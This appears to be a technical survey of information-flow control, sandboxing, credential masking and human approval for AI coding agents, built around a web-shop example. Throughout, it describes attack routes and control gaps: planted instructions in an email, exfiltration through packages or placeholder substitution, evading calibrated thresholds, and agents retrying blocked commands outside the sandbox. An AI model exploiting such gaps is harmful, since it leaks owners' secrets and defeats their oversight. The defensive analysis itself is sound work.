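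*GIF* calculates how much small changes in each part of the input would change the output. In one case, it correctly found no flow from an address that the output didn't use, whereas a measure based on the model's attention attributed 9% to it. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that such calculations fail when the model is confident. The calculated effect is multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the word it chose. If p is 0.999, this factor is 0.001, and the calculated effect almost disappears even if the input decided the answer. Such confidence is common. In one in five outputs, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave less than 1% of the probability to other words.

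Sightline, Xu and colleagues' own tool, uses attention, the set of weights that determines how much each position in a text draws on earlier positions. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, only attention moves information from one position to another. Xu and colleagues prove that, at least to a first approximation, a piece of text can't affect the output unless later positions attend to it.

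The proof alone doesn't allow a system to drop labels, because in practice a model attends to all its input at least slightly. A model can also attend strongly to text it doesn't use, or base its answer on text it barely attends to. Sightline therefore learns from annotated examples which patterns of attention indicate real use, and sets its threshold so that it misses no more than a chosen share of real flows.

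Xu and colleagues tested Sightline on prompts from 2,103 groups of related open-source repositories. Only 12% to 14% of the inputs did not reach the output, so the safe assumption that every input does was right about most of them. With the permitted miss rate set at 1%, Sightline correctly dropped 43.9% to 65.6% of the unnecessary labels. If 13 of 100 inputs went unused, it would drop the labels of about 6 to 9 of them and wrongly drop the label of about one of the other 87. Each check took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds.

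In a test with an agent, Sightline removed about half the labels from unused inputs, and no attack got past a trusted-action policy. Removing these labels matters more for an agent than for a single prompt, because an agent carries every unnecessary label into its later steps.

The 1% is an average over prompts that resemble those used to set the threshold. An attacker can write text that doesn't resemble them, and then the guarantee doesn't apply. Even without an attacker, an owner may not accept a 1% chance of losing the label on a payment key. Providers of hosted models also generally don't reveal attention weights, but Sightline can feed the same text to an open model and read its attention instead, which worked about as well in the tests.

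*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests recording how much information an output carries about each source, rather than just a yes-or-no label. A policy could then allow small flows and block large ones. Someone would still have to choose the limit, and even a small flow can reveal all of a short password.

### Auditing the agent's log

NeuroTaint, which Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) present in *Ghost in the Agent*, looks for flows after the agent has acted. It records the agent's tool calls and results and stores labels with anything the agent saves to memory, so it can connect a document read on Monday with a report written on Thursday. For each sink, such as a sent email, it compares the outgoing text with the untrusted sources the agent had read:

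1. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source when the agent read it.
2. It checks how much of the wording the two texts share.
3. It compares their meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. It also does this for short sections of the source, in case only one paragraph mattered.
4. If nothing matches, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained neutral text.

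The last step can catch a source that influenced the agent even when none of the source's words appear in the agent's output. For instance, a planted search result might make the agent choose a different tool, while the call contains only the user's data.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios, half of them with a real flow. It found 187 of the 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms. Their version of FIDES found 108 flows and raised 106 false alarms. NeuroTaint had an F1 score of 0.928 and FIDES had 0.522, where F1 combines missed flows and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The audit averaged 0.25 seconds per unit of the agent's work.

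The comparison probably makes FIDES look worse than it is. The FIDES baseline flagged nothing at all on four of the 20 agent frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. That may reflect how Cai and colleagues connected it to those frameworks. They also used FIDES to detect completed flows, although it is designed to refuse calls before they happen. They built the benchmark themselves because they knew of no existing one that labels these flows. A later survey, *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests the complete chain of influence in an agent's run.

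NeuroTaint detects leaks only after they happen, so by the time it reports that an email contained the payment key, the recipient already has the key. Its results are also uncertain because they depend on similarity thresholds and a model's judgement. Ten of its 13 misses involved text that had changed too much for the comparisons to recognise. It also monitors only what tools receive and return, so if a malicious package sends out the key from inside a shell command, NeuroTaint has no outgoing text to compare.

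### A second model that decides what may leave

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) considers a different danger, in which a personal assistant holds someone's private records and another person uses ordinary requests, without any prompt injection, to persuade it to reveal them. Defences that tell the assistant to protect privacy fail when it doesn't recognise a request as a privacy matter.

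The FlowSeal system starts with a list of sensitive records and their owners. Once the agent has read a record, FlowSeal treats everything the agent writes as possibly derived from it. Ordinary code intercepts each outgoing message or document edit, allows it if the destination is trusted, blocks it if the destination is blacklisted, and otherwise sends it to a separate checking model. That model receives only the protected records and the proposed text, not the conversation, and returns "SAFE" or "BLOCKED".

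FlowSeal applies the safe assumption and then lets a model lower the label. Shim and colleagues prove that no protected record can reach an unauthorised destination unless the checking model makes a mistake. In FIDES as published, ordinary code makes the policy decision, although Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves enforcement to the language model. FlowSeal depends more on a model's judgement at this point than FIDES does.

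In simulated tests, FlowSeal let through between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items, depending on the attack. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% achieved with the best prompt-based defence, and took 37% longer than with no defence. Shim and colleagues also tested the system with the checking model replaced by fixed answers. Always answering "SAFE" leaked 24.9% of the items in one attack, compared with 0.5% for the full system, while always answering "BLOCKED" prevented the agent from completing any harmless tasks.

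The checker's main weakness is detecting paraphrase, so it probably won't recognise a payment key that a program has encoded. It also needs the protected records to compare with the text. If it runs on a provider's servers, each check sends the key to the provider, which is what the owner wanted to avoid.

FlowSeal also blocks much of the sharing people want. In a test where the records' owner would agree to release them if asked, the prompt-based defences delivered 61% to 86% of the records, while FlowSeal delivered 32.7%, largely because its agent asked for consent less often.

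## How much useful work does label tracking block?

Label creep is the spread of restrictive labels to data and actions that have little to do with the original secret. Under the safe assumption about a model's context, reading one secret can restrict every later step, even steps the secret did not affect.

### Ten calls and one secret

Suppose the web shop's owner asks the agent to find out why payments fail, update the payment library, and tidy the public help page. The job takes ten tool calls, and the third opens `logs/test.log`, which has the payment key's label. The package registry, the help page and the public list of changes have fixed public labels. In the last column, a second agent with its own context handles the log.

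| Call | What the agent does | One shared context | Two separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the checkout code | free | free |
| 2 | Lists the installed packages | free | free |
| 3 | Reads `logs/test.log` | takes the label | second agent takes the label |
| 4 | Searches the log for earlier failures | restricted | restricted |
| 5 | Saves a diagnosis in a private folder | restricted | restricted |
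| 6 | Looks up the payment library in the registry | restricted | free |
| 7 | Installs the new version | restricted | free |
| 8 | Corrects a spelling on the help page | restricted | free |
| 9 | Adds a line to the public list of changes | restricted | free |
| 10 | Publishes the help page | restricted | free |
| | **Restricted calls after the third** | **7** | **2** |

The policy still allows a restricted call if its destination may hold the secret. It allows calls 4 and 5 because the log is already secret and the private folder is allowed to become secret. In the single context it refuses calls 6 to 10, which are half the job, while the two contexts can complete the whole job.

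The split works only while the main agent doesn't need anything from the log. If the second agent reports that the library is out of date, that report has the label too. Once the main agent reads it, calls 6 to 10 are restricted again and the total is back to seven.

Reading more never helps. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove this for a permission system whose labels, like those in FIDES, combine permitted readers with a level of trust. Suppose the agent starts with readers R₀ and trust t₀, then takes in n results with readers A₁ to Aₙ and trust levels r₁ to rₙ. Its label becomes

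(R₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ, min(t₀, r₁, …, rₙ))

The label's set of permitted readers can't grow and its trust level can't rise, so no later read will lift a restriction. The label can tighten only a limited number of times, because each tightening must remove a reader or lower the trust level. With four readers and two trust levels, it can tighten at most five times, after which the agent's output is untrusted and nobody may read it.

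### Dividing the work among more agents

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an organisation can gain by arranging its agents well, before it has to lower any labels. The study simulated more than 9,000 tasks without using a language model. Each task was a random graph of tool calls, some of which needed the results of others. The simulation divided the calls among several agents and marked some calls as sensitive. An agent kept every label it encountered, even if it had only forwarded a message between two other agents.

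They defined the loss of useful work as

loss = high-sensitivity calls ÷ all calls

A call counts if it brings in the sensitive label or runs in a context that already has it. In the ten-call job, the third call therefore counts too, and the loss is 8/10 with one context and 3/10 with two. Some loss is unavoidable, so Gregory and colleagues also subtracted the loss of an ideal arrangement, in which agents have direct links exactly where the task requires them. They called the remainder excess loss. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, it came to:

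| Arrangement | How the agents communicate | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Through one central agent | about 5 percentage points |
| Hierarchy | Through two managers and a supervisor | about 4 |
| Ring | Each with two neighbours | about 3 |
| Mesh | Each directly with every other | about 0 |

In a star, every message goes through the central agent, which soon picks up the label and passes it to the agents it serves afterwards. Across nine arrangements, the rank correlation between density (the share of possible direct links that exist) and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always lost less. Nine arrangements is a small sample, and density can't be the whole explanation. The hierarchy lost less than the star even though it is sparser, with 7 of its 28 possible links compared with the star's 5 of 15.

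Direct links also add monitoring work. A mesh of five agents has 10 links and a mesh of 20 has 190. Spreading a task over more agents reduced the loss, and so did giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents, much as the second agent took over the log. But even the ideal arrangement lost work, because a call that depends on a sensitive result can't avoid its label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't remove the loss and that agents will also need some form of declassification.

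The simulation can't show how large the loss would be on a real project. Software tasks aren't random graphs, and the formula counts every labelled call, including ones like calls 4 and 5 that a policy would allow. The simulated agents also couldn't change their plans. A real agent could do calls 6 to 10 of the web shop's job first and open the log afterwards, which would leave only two restricted calls even in a single context. But it would have to know the rules in advance.

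### An agent that knows the rules

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents such an agent, Prudentia, built on top of FIDES. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model but doesn't tell the model each tool's policy. Prudentia shows the model the tools' policies and the label on the model's context. It also instructs the model to explain, before opening any hidden text, why it needs the text and which tool calls it plans to make next.

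They also proposed two measures. A person can still approve a call that breaks the policy, so let v be the number of policy-breaking calls in one run.

- **Intervention load** is the sum of v over all the tasks the agent completes.
- **Completion within k interventions** is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with v ≤ k.

Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, completes four of them with 0, 0, 2 and 5 approvals, and fails the fifth. Its load is 7. It completes 40% of the tasks with no approvals, 60% with at most two, and 80% with no limit on approvals.

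Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the drawbacks of label tracking. Those studies gave the protected agent no human help and compared it with an unprotected agent that, in practice, would need a person to approve every consequential action. On the AgentDojo benchmark with OpenAI's o3-mini model, an agent that asked every time needed an average of 48.2 approvals for the whole set of tasks. Adding basic label tracking cut this to 32.4 with the same completion rate, because the labels identified calls that nobody needed to check.

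Prudentia's results against FIDES depended heavily on the model:

| Model | FIDES, completed with no intervention | Prudentia, completed with no intervention | FIDES, load | Prudentia, load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 42.5% | 7.8 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 50.1% | 59.1% | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | 53.2% | 59.4% | 36.8 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% | 72.7% | 41.3 | 7.3 |

Prudentia's headline figures are up to 9% more tasks completed without intervention (a 9-point gain, with o3-mini) and up to 1.9 times fewer interventions (with o4-mini). GPT-5's gains were much larger on both measures. GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning model of the four, did worse with Prudentia than with FIDES. Planning around a policy seems to take a capable model, so the gains may well be larger with current ones.

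The load leaves out failed tasks, so it can mislead on its own. FIDES has a low load with GPT-4o partly because it completed only 56.3% of the tasks, while the agent with basic label tracking completed 72.2%.

On WASP, a benchmark of attacks on agents that use websites, Prudentia needed no interventions. The ordinary tasks are to comment on a post or upvote it, which the agent can do without reading what other users wrote. FIDES performs about as well on these tasks, so the lack of interventions mostly reflects the tasks themselves.

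The extra planning raises the cost. With GPT-4o, the average AgentDojo task cost 3.9 to 6.3 cents with Prudentia and 1.5 to 3.3 cents with FIDES, depending on the type of task. As in the original FIDES tests, neither agent hid text on the grounds that it was secret, so the savings are weak evidence about cases involving a payment key.

### One endorsement or ten approvals

Much of the saving comes from endorsement. For example, a user might ask the agent to work through a ten-item to-do list in an untrusted email. Each item needs a call that the policy allows only from a trusted context.

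If the agent opens the email without asking, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. The agent can instead ask the user to endorse the email first, which keeps the context trusted and lets the ten calls go ahead, so the user makes one decision instead of ten.

With a single item, the two methods require the same number of user interventions. Endorsement is unnecessary if no later call needs a trusted context, so Prudentia lets the model choose. In one published run, a user wanted a summary of the day's appointments and a link from an email. The model determined that it only needed to display text, so it opened everything without endorsement and finished with no interventions.

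Endorsing the email once also approves every item in it. If the seventh item is a planted instruction to forward the mailbox to a stranger, a user who endorses the email after reading the first few lines has approved that too. With ten separate requests, the forwarding call would appear on its own just before it ran, but that helps only if the user is still reading the requests by then.

### How carefully do people read requests?

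Kolluri and colleagues didn't test Prudentia with people. They assumed that a person would approve the calls a task needs and stop the harmful ones.

The evidence on real users is discouraging. Anthropic was already warning in October 2025 of "approval fatigue", where people who constantly click "approve" may stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that this appeared within weeks of Claude Code's launch and that users approved about 93% of its requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

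A controlled study that Anthropic describes in the August post is better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, since most requests are harmless. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own reviewer. But these limitations don't easily explain why the refusal rate was lower later in a session.

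Developers partly recognise this in themselves. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, a survey of 115 software practitioners by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), just under half said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Zhong and colleagues found that user review had played a part in 105 of their 290 reports of file misuse, and in 80 of those the user had turned on automatic approval.

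The obvious remedy is to ask less often, as Claude Code does for commands inside its sandbox. In *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic reports an 84% fall in permission requests, but doesn't give the original number or say whether people read the remaining requests more carefully. Anthropic also calls sandboxing "high-maintenance", because the owner has to configure each new capability. The 84% can't be compared directly with Prudentia's reduction, because Prudentia started from an agent that already asked only about calls that broke a label policy.

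Fewer approval requests don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions. One group decided on every action. Another first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, such as spending money. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group that set them blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach.

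The rules themselves were rarely to blame. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The group that decided on every action approved 40% of the overreaching ones. Yan can't say why, since the two groups' procedures differed in several ways. Perhaps people who had written rules assumed the rules were protecting them.

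People seem to push back on some larger decisions. In Anthropic's August figures, Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of individual requests. People might likewise pay closer attention when endorsing a whole email than when giving ten small approvals. But users reject plans for many reasons unrelated to security, such as disliking the design.

### Who should be able to release a secret?

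Prudentia lets users endorse untrusted data but not declassify secret data. Kolluri and colleagues left declassification out because whether secret data should be released depends so much on the situation. They think users can account for the situation better by approving individual tool calls than by lowering a label once for all later uses.

The payment key example supports their view. If the owner declassified `logs/test.log` so that the agent could send an error report to the payment company, the agent could also send the log to the registry or quote it on the public help page. Approving only the message would release the log to the payment company alone. The drawback is that every release needs a new request, and people stop reading such requests.

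An owner can avoid many approval requests while the agent works by deciding in advance what it may release. Zhang notes that research on declassification sorts release rules by what a system releases, who may release it, where and when. The owner can specify all four for the key by allowing the payment helper to send it to the payment company during a trial payment.

The log is harder, because the agent needs the error message next to the key. Kravchenko and colleagues handle such cases with sanitizers and rulings. A sanitizer is a registered program, much like the log cleaner in the type-enforcement example, whose output gets a less restrictive label. A ruling comes from an authority outside the agent, such as a person or a fixed rule, and permits one exact call, once. A ruling doesn't change any label, so the agent can't reuse it to send the log elsewhere. When APPA blocks a call, it reports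 to the agent which of these remedies might work. It also offers child branches, which are temporary copies of the agent that can read restricted data and return a short answer in a fixed format.

These remedies made a large difference in tests on 20 simulated office tasks. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the runs, compared with 56.5% without child branches and 35% without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in any version. APPA also did far better than two setups based on FIDES, but that comparison isn't very informative because their policies couldn't express several of the rules in the test. As with FIDES's restricted answers, the fixed format doesn't make an answer safe to release, so the owner has to decide in advance who may see it.

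The agent shouldn't decide whether to release a secret, because an attacker who has misled it could get the release just by asking. Several researchers give the decision to a separate model instead, such as FlowSeal's checker. *GIF* describes another, which returns "Allow" or "Deny" based on how strongly a call was influenced by labelled text. Zhang gives models less power in Agent libOS, where a model's judgement can block a release or pass the question to someone else but can't permit the release.

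For a payment key, Zhang's arrangement seems safer, because the agent can try again after a mistaken refusal but nobody can undo a mistaken release. In Anthropic's March tests, its automated reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls and missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out. That is good for an extra check, but if it had been the only check, about 57 of those attempts would have succeeded.

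People will still have to decide some permission requests, and labels could make those requests more informative. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 61.7% of practitioners said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, yet 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only permissions. A request to read `logs/test.log` looks harmless because it is read-only. A harness that tracks labels could also show that the file contains data from `.env` and that its contents will go to the model provider. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users the labels and the data's origin, but they leave the design of such requests to future work.

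## How can the controls be combined on a real project?

The right control for each piece of data depends on what has to read it. Suppose the web shop's owner has an SSH key for the production server, the payment key, and a file of customer orders. The agent never needs the SSH key. The checkout test needs the payment key, but the model doesn't. The model has to read the orders because the owner wants the agent to find out why the shop charged some customers twice.

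### A key the agent never needs

The SSH key shouldn't be anywhere the agent can reach. The owner can run the whole harness in a container or virtual machine that holds the project but not the home folder. The owner then needs no deny-list pattern for the key, because the file isn't in the agent's environment.

The project folder may contain secrets of its own. In its secure deployment guide, Anthropic warns that even read-only access to a code folder can expose credentials, and suggests giving the agent a copy of only the source files it needs. The copy can also leave out the Git history, which may hold old versions of a secret. But then the agent can't look up why someone changed a line, and the owner has to bring the agent's edits back into the real project. If anyone has ever committed the key, the owner should cancel it and get a new one so that any forgotten copies no longer work.

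An agent may need to use an SSH key without reading it, for example to push code to a server. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes how Docker's sandboxes allow this. The key stays on the host machine, and programs in the sandbox can send signing requests to a program on the host, but they can't read or copy the key. For Claude Code on the web, Anthropic also restricts what the agent can do with its GitHub login. A proxy adds the real login only after checking details such as whether the agent is pushing to the branch configured for it.

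### A key that a program needs but the model does not

Claude Code can mask a credential, which means giving programs a placeholder instead of the real value. In the web shop, Anthropic's method would work like this:

1. The owner supplies the payment key as an environment variable, marks the variable as masked, and names the payment company's host as the only one that may receive the key.
2. The agent runs the checkout test in the sandbox. The test finds a placeholder in the variable, which Claude Code creates for that session.
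3. The test puts the placeholder in its payment request.
4. The proxy outside the sandbox decrypts the request, replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request to the payment company.

If the payment fails, the test framework writes the placeholder to `logs/test.log`, and the agent can safely read the log. Nothing has to track the key through files, because the test never had it. The owner still has to check that the payment company doesn't repeat the key in its replies.

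The owner must name the host, because otherwise the proxy inserts the real key into requests to every approved host. A malicious package could then send the placeholder to the package registry, and the proxy would replace it with the real key before forwarding the request.

Some setup mistakes only make the test fail, but others can expose the key. The proxy can replace the placeholder only if it decrypts traffic, an experimental setting that is off by default. Without it, the payment company receives the placeholder and rejects the request, so the test fails but the key stays secret. Masking part of a file is riskier. On Linux, the owner can write a pattern that finds the key in a settings file, and programs then read a copy with the placeholder in place of the key. If the pattern finds nothing, Claude Code by default lets them read the real file. On macOS, programs in the sandbox can't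 read a masked file at all.

Masking applies only to commands in the sandbox, so the built-in file reader would still show the real `.env`. A deny rule on `.env` would prevent that, but Claude Code copies such rules into its sandbox, where they may block the masked copy too. A cleaner option is to delete `.env` and load the variable from a password manager when starting Claude Code. The owner should also turn off retries outside the sandbox, because a test retried there would get the real key. Hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access, so the owner has to trust them too.

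Docker avoids most of these gaps by putting the whole agent in the sandbox. The real key stays in the host's password store, and a proxy on the host adds it to requests to identify the sender. The file reader and shell inside the sandbox can access only a placeholder for the key. However, an add-on can ask Docker to pass the real login token into the sandbox, and some third-party agents store a real token there when the user logs in from inside.

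Docker also has an experimental option that replaces the placeholder wherever it appears in a request, for keys that belong elsewhere in the request. That could be dangerous with a host that publishes what it receives. If an attacker persuaded the agent to post the placeholder in a public comment, the proxy would replace it with the real key, and the host would publish the key.

Keeping the key in a secrets manager doesn't help if the agent's environment eventually receives it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code the agent writes can read the key there, and recommends using a proxy outside the environment to add the key to requests.

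Masking fails when a program uses the key to calculate something instead of sending the key as text. Requests to Amazon's cloud services, for example, carry a signature calculated from the secret key, and a placeholder produces the wrong signature. Claude Code's proxy can re-sign most of these requests with the real key, but there are exceptions, such as streaming uploads. If the payment company has its own signature scheme, the owner will need a helper built for that scheme.

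An agent can still do harm with a hidden key. Modal's *Inject Secrets into a Sandbox with a proxy Sidecar* points out that the sandbox can use the key any number of times, and suggests limiting the number of requests or the paths they may reach. A misled agent in the web shop could issue refunds without reading the payment key. The owner should give the test a key that works only for trial payments, if the payment company offers one.

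### A program that must read the real file

Masking doesn't help with the proprietary modules in Roy's physics project, because a compiler can't build a solver from a placeholder. For such files, Roy describes a trusted broker, a second user account that holds the protected files and runs one fixed job. In its request, the agent specifies only a version of its own code. The broker builds the solver from that version and the protected modules, using a recipe the agent can't edit, and returns a filtered reply.

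Roy also considered ActPlane, which tracks labels in the kernel. The compiler would inherit the agent's label, so the kernel would block its access to the modules and the build would fail. If the owner made an exception for the compiler, the agent could start it directly and read what it printed, whereas with a broker the agent never starts the compiler.

The protection then depends on the filter. If the broker passes on a compiler error that quotes a line from a protected module, the model sees that line. If the broker returns only "failed", the agent can't correct its mistake, and Roy notes that this removes the cycle of editing, building and fixing that made the agent useful.

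As a compromise, the owner could have the broker quote lines from the agent's own files but give only the file name and line number for errors in protected modules. That should be enough for the agent to fix many mistakes in its own code. Some information would still leak, because an error message about a line in the agent's own code may name functions and types from the protected modules.

The broker also has to treat the agent's code as untrusted. If it runs the agent's tests under the account that can read the modules, a test can open a module and print it. The broker should build the solver under that account and run the tests under an account that cannot read the modules.

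Someone also has to maintain the broker's recipe. If the agent's change needs a new library or build option, the work may stop until that person adds it. Roy therefore recommends a broker for protected files that seldom change and are separate from the code the agent edits.

### Records the agent must read

The model can't find the double charges without reading the orders, so the orders will enter its context. If an outside provider hosts the model, the owner first has to accept that the provider can read them, or switch to a model on the shop's own hardware. It also helps to give the agent only the data it needs, which is order numbers, amounts and times, but probably not names or addresses.

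The project also needs information-flow control to limit where the data can go next. The owner would label the orders with their permitted readers, such as the shop's staff, the payment company and the model provider. As in FIDES, everything the model writes after reading the orders gets the same label, and ordinary code checks that label at each sink.

Data can leave a coding agent through more sinks than its shell's network connection. An MCP server can send email or post to an issue tracker, and the built-in web tool can send data in the URLs it requests. Committing to a public repository publishes text, and exporting logs to a monitoring company discloses their contents. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the checks can be in different places, such as a network proxy and a tool gateway, as long as together they cover every action.

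An owner whose harness has no labels can treat a whole session as labelled. In Claude Code, that would mean a separate session with the orders and no MCP servers. The owner would deny the web tools, turn off retries outside the sandbox, and use an empty strict host list, so that Claude Code refuses connections instead of prompting for approval. The agent would write its findings to a private folder, and a person would decide what to release. Like a labelled process in Flume, the agent would lose outside access, so it couldn't install a library or publish a correction in that session.

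### Which control stops which route?

In this table, the sandbox surrounds only the shell, as in Claude Code. "File kept out" means the whole harness runs in an environment without the file. "Yes" means the control stops protected data from getting through by that route.

| Route | Deny list | Shell sandbox | File kept out | Masked key | Broker | Labels checked at sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
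| Built-in read | Yes | No | Yes | If no readable file holds the key | Yes | No, but the context gets the label |
| Search | Built-in search, best effort | Shell searches, if the path is denied | Yes | If no readable file holds the key | Yes | No, but the context gets the label |
| Shell program | Only recognised commands that name the file | If the path is denied and the program stays inside | Yes | If the program stays inside | If the agent can't change the job | No, but its output gets the label if the system tracks reads |
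| Derived file | Only if listed | Only if listed | If no copy came in with the project | If replies don't repeat the key | If the filter removes protected text | If labels spread to files |
| Version history | No | If it hides the history too | If the copy leaves out the history | If nobody ever committed the key | If the agent's repository never held the file | If the history has a label |
| MCP server | No | No | If the server can't reach the file either | If the server never gets the real key | If the server can't use the broker's account | If a gateway labels its results |
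| Model's own summary | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the key never reached the model | Only for text the filter removed | If the summary keeps the context's label |
| Network send | No | Limits hosts, not data | Yes | If only the right host gets the key | If the job has no other connection | If every exit has a check |

Together, the deny list and the shell sandbox work best on the top rows of the table. They leave most of the lower rows open, which fits Roy's finding that five of fifteen routes got past both. The other controls do better on the lower rows but depend on more conditions, and one overlooked copy of a secret can defeat several of them. For instance, if the payment key is also in an old deployment script, masking the variable doesn't protect that copy.

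### Testing with a harmless marker

The owner can check many of these conditions with a marker, a random string that appears nowhere else. The test should use a copy of the project without real secrets, but with the same settings:

1. Put a marker in a fake `.env`, and a different one in a file the agent may read. The second shows whether the search in step 4 works.
2. Recreate the indirect routes. Let a test program copy the fake key to a log, and commit a fake secret and then delete it. Use a different marker for each route, so that a leaked one identifies where it came from.
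3. Ask the agent to retrieve the markers by each route in the table, including through its MCP servers.
4. Search the session transcript, the project, the temporary folders and the proxy's log for the markers.

To test masking, the owner can use a marker as the fake key and send it to their own server. The server should receive the marker, while the log and transcript should contain only the placeholder.

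Anthropic advises asking the agent to run such checks, because commands the user types into Claude Code usually run outside the sandbox. If the agent offers to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox, the user should decline, because the retry would not test the sandbox.

Finding the marker proves there is a leak, but a clean result is weaker evidence that there is none. As in Roy's decoy test, each refusal is evidence about only one wording of one command. A search for the marker also misses encoded or paraphrased copies. Since the products change often, the owner should repeat the test after each update.

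Some checks should run every time before the agent starts. Claude Code has a setting that makes it exit if its sandbox isn't available. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller set of checks used in its experiments. Direct checks confirm that each restriction refuses the operation it should. Adversarial checks try to get around them, for example through a child process. Enablement checks confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required check fails, the software discards the environment and the agent never starts. Enablement checks matter on real projects too, because an owner whose build keeps failing may be tempted to exempt the build from the sandbox.

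### How much do stricter limits cost?

In that August 2026 study, Davidovich and colleagues measured how operating-system limits affect ordinary work. They ran 12 models in coding harnesses on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three policies. The open policy gave the agent administrator rights and unrestricted network access. The middle policy removed only the administrator rights. The strict policy also made the disk read-only outside a few working folders, sent all traffic through a proxy with 205 approved domains, and blocked other ways of gaining privileges.

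Seven tasks became impossible under the strict policy, for example because they required installing a program in a protected folder. These are the results for the other 82:

| Outcome | Open | No administrator rights | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

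Most of the loss came from removing administrator rights. A coding agent on a programmer's own machine usually lacks those rights already, so the last two columns may be the better guide for that programmer. They differ by only 1.8 percentage points.

The effect varied widely between models. Across all 89 tasks, Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points under the strict policy and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3. The average cost per task rose by 16% with GPT-5.6 Luna and by 167% with Grok 4.5. With three runs per task, small differences between models are weak evidence.

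Blocked agents rarely gave up. In a closer study of two tasks, the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source when the agent couldn't install it. The agents weren't told about the limits and saw only ordinary errors when they hit them. An owner might save some of that effort by describing the limits in the project's instruction file, but Davidovich and colleagues didn't test this.

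They found that running each task's reference solution under the strict policy helped predict the loss. On the 50 tasks where the reference solution still worked, the agents' success rate barely changed, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 tasks that needed a different solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. The owner of a real project can do something similar by running the usual build and tests inside the sandbox before giving the agent any work.

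The study measured how much the limits hindered the agent, but not how well they protected anything. The strict policy left every file readable, so it would not have hidden `.env`. Its list of allowed domains included Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where an attacker can rent storage. An owner with secrets to protect needs a shorter list, which may hinder the agent more than these figures suggest. OpenAI uses a compromise for its own staff's use of Codex, allowing the hosts it expects, blocking some others and requiring approval for unfamiliar ones.

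### What the deny list is still for

If a sandbox covers only shell commands, the agent's built-in file reader still needs deny rules. The University of Vermont recommends these rules for any path the agent should never touch.

According to Anthropic, such a rule also makes Claude Code try to keep a denied file out of the context when the user mentions it in a prompt or has it open in a connected editor, even though the agent didn't ask for it. The shell sandbox doesn't affect either case. Claude Code ignores rules in a `.claudeignore` file, so an owner who carries over that habit from another product has no protection.

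For the web shop, a short deny list would cover `.env` and its variants, the SSH folder, the customer orders in ordinary sessions, and any files known to contain copies of these. It would also deny whole tools that a session doesn't need, such as the web tool in the session that reads the orders.

### What to log

The owner needs records to find out how data got out and to notice missing controls. Soldani reports that Claude Code can export permission decisions, changes of permission mode and connections to outside services, each with an identifier for the prompt that led to it. Roy uses a hook to record every command the agent submits. Neither record shows which files a program opened or what it sent, so the owner also needs the proxy's log and, where available, the kernel's. A broker should record the version it built and the reply it returned. Every release of labelled data should be logged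 with its destination and the person or rule that allowed it.

These logs can also become derived files. Recording paths, hosts, labels and decisions is safer than recording file contents or whole requests. The owner should also store the logs where the agent can't read or change them.

Refusal counts are easy to misread. In tests by Davidovich and colleagues, runs that hit a network block had an average of 10.5 refusals. They estimate that 62% of all network refusals came from repeat attempts to reach a host the proxy had already blocked in the same run. Many of these may have been automatic retries by a package installer, which can't be told apart from an agent's deliberate attempts in the records. A new host or a newly denied file is therefore a better reason to investigate than a high total. A low total doesn't show that the key is safe, because an agent can read it from a log that isn't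 on the deny list without causing a refusal.
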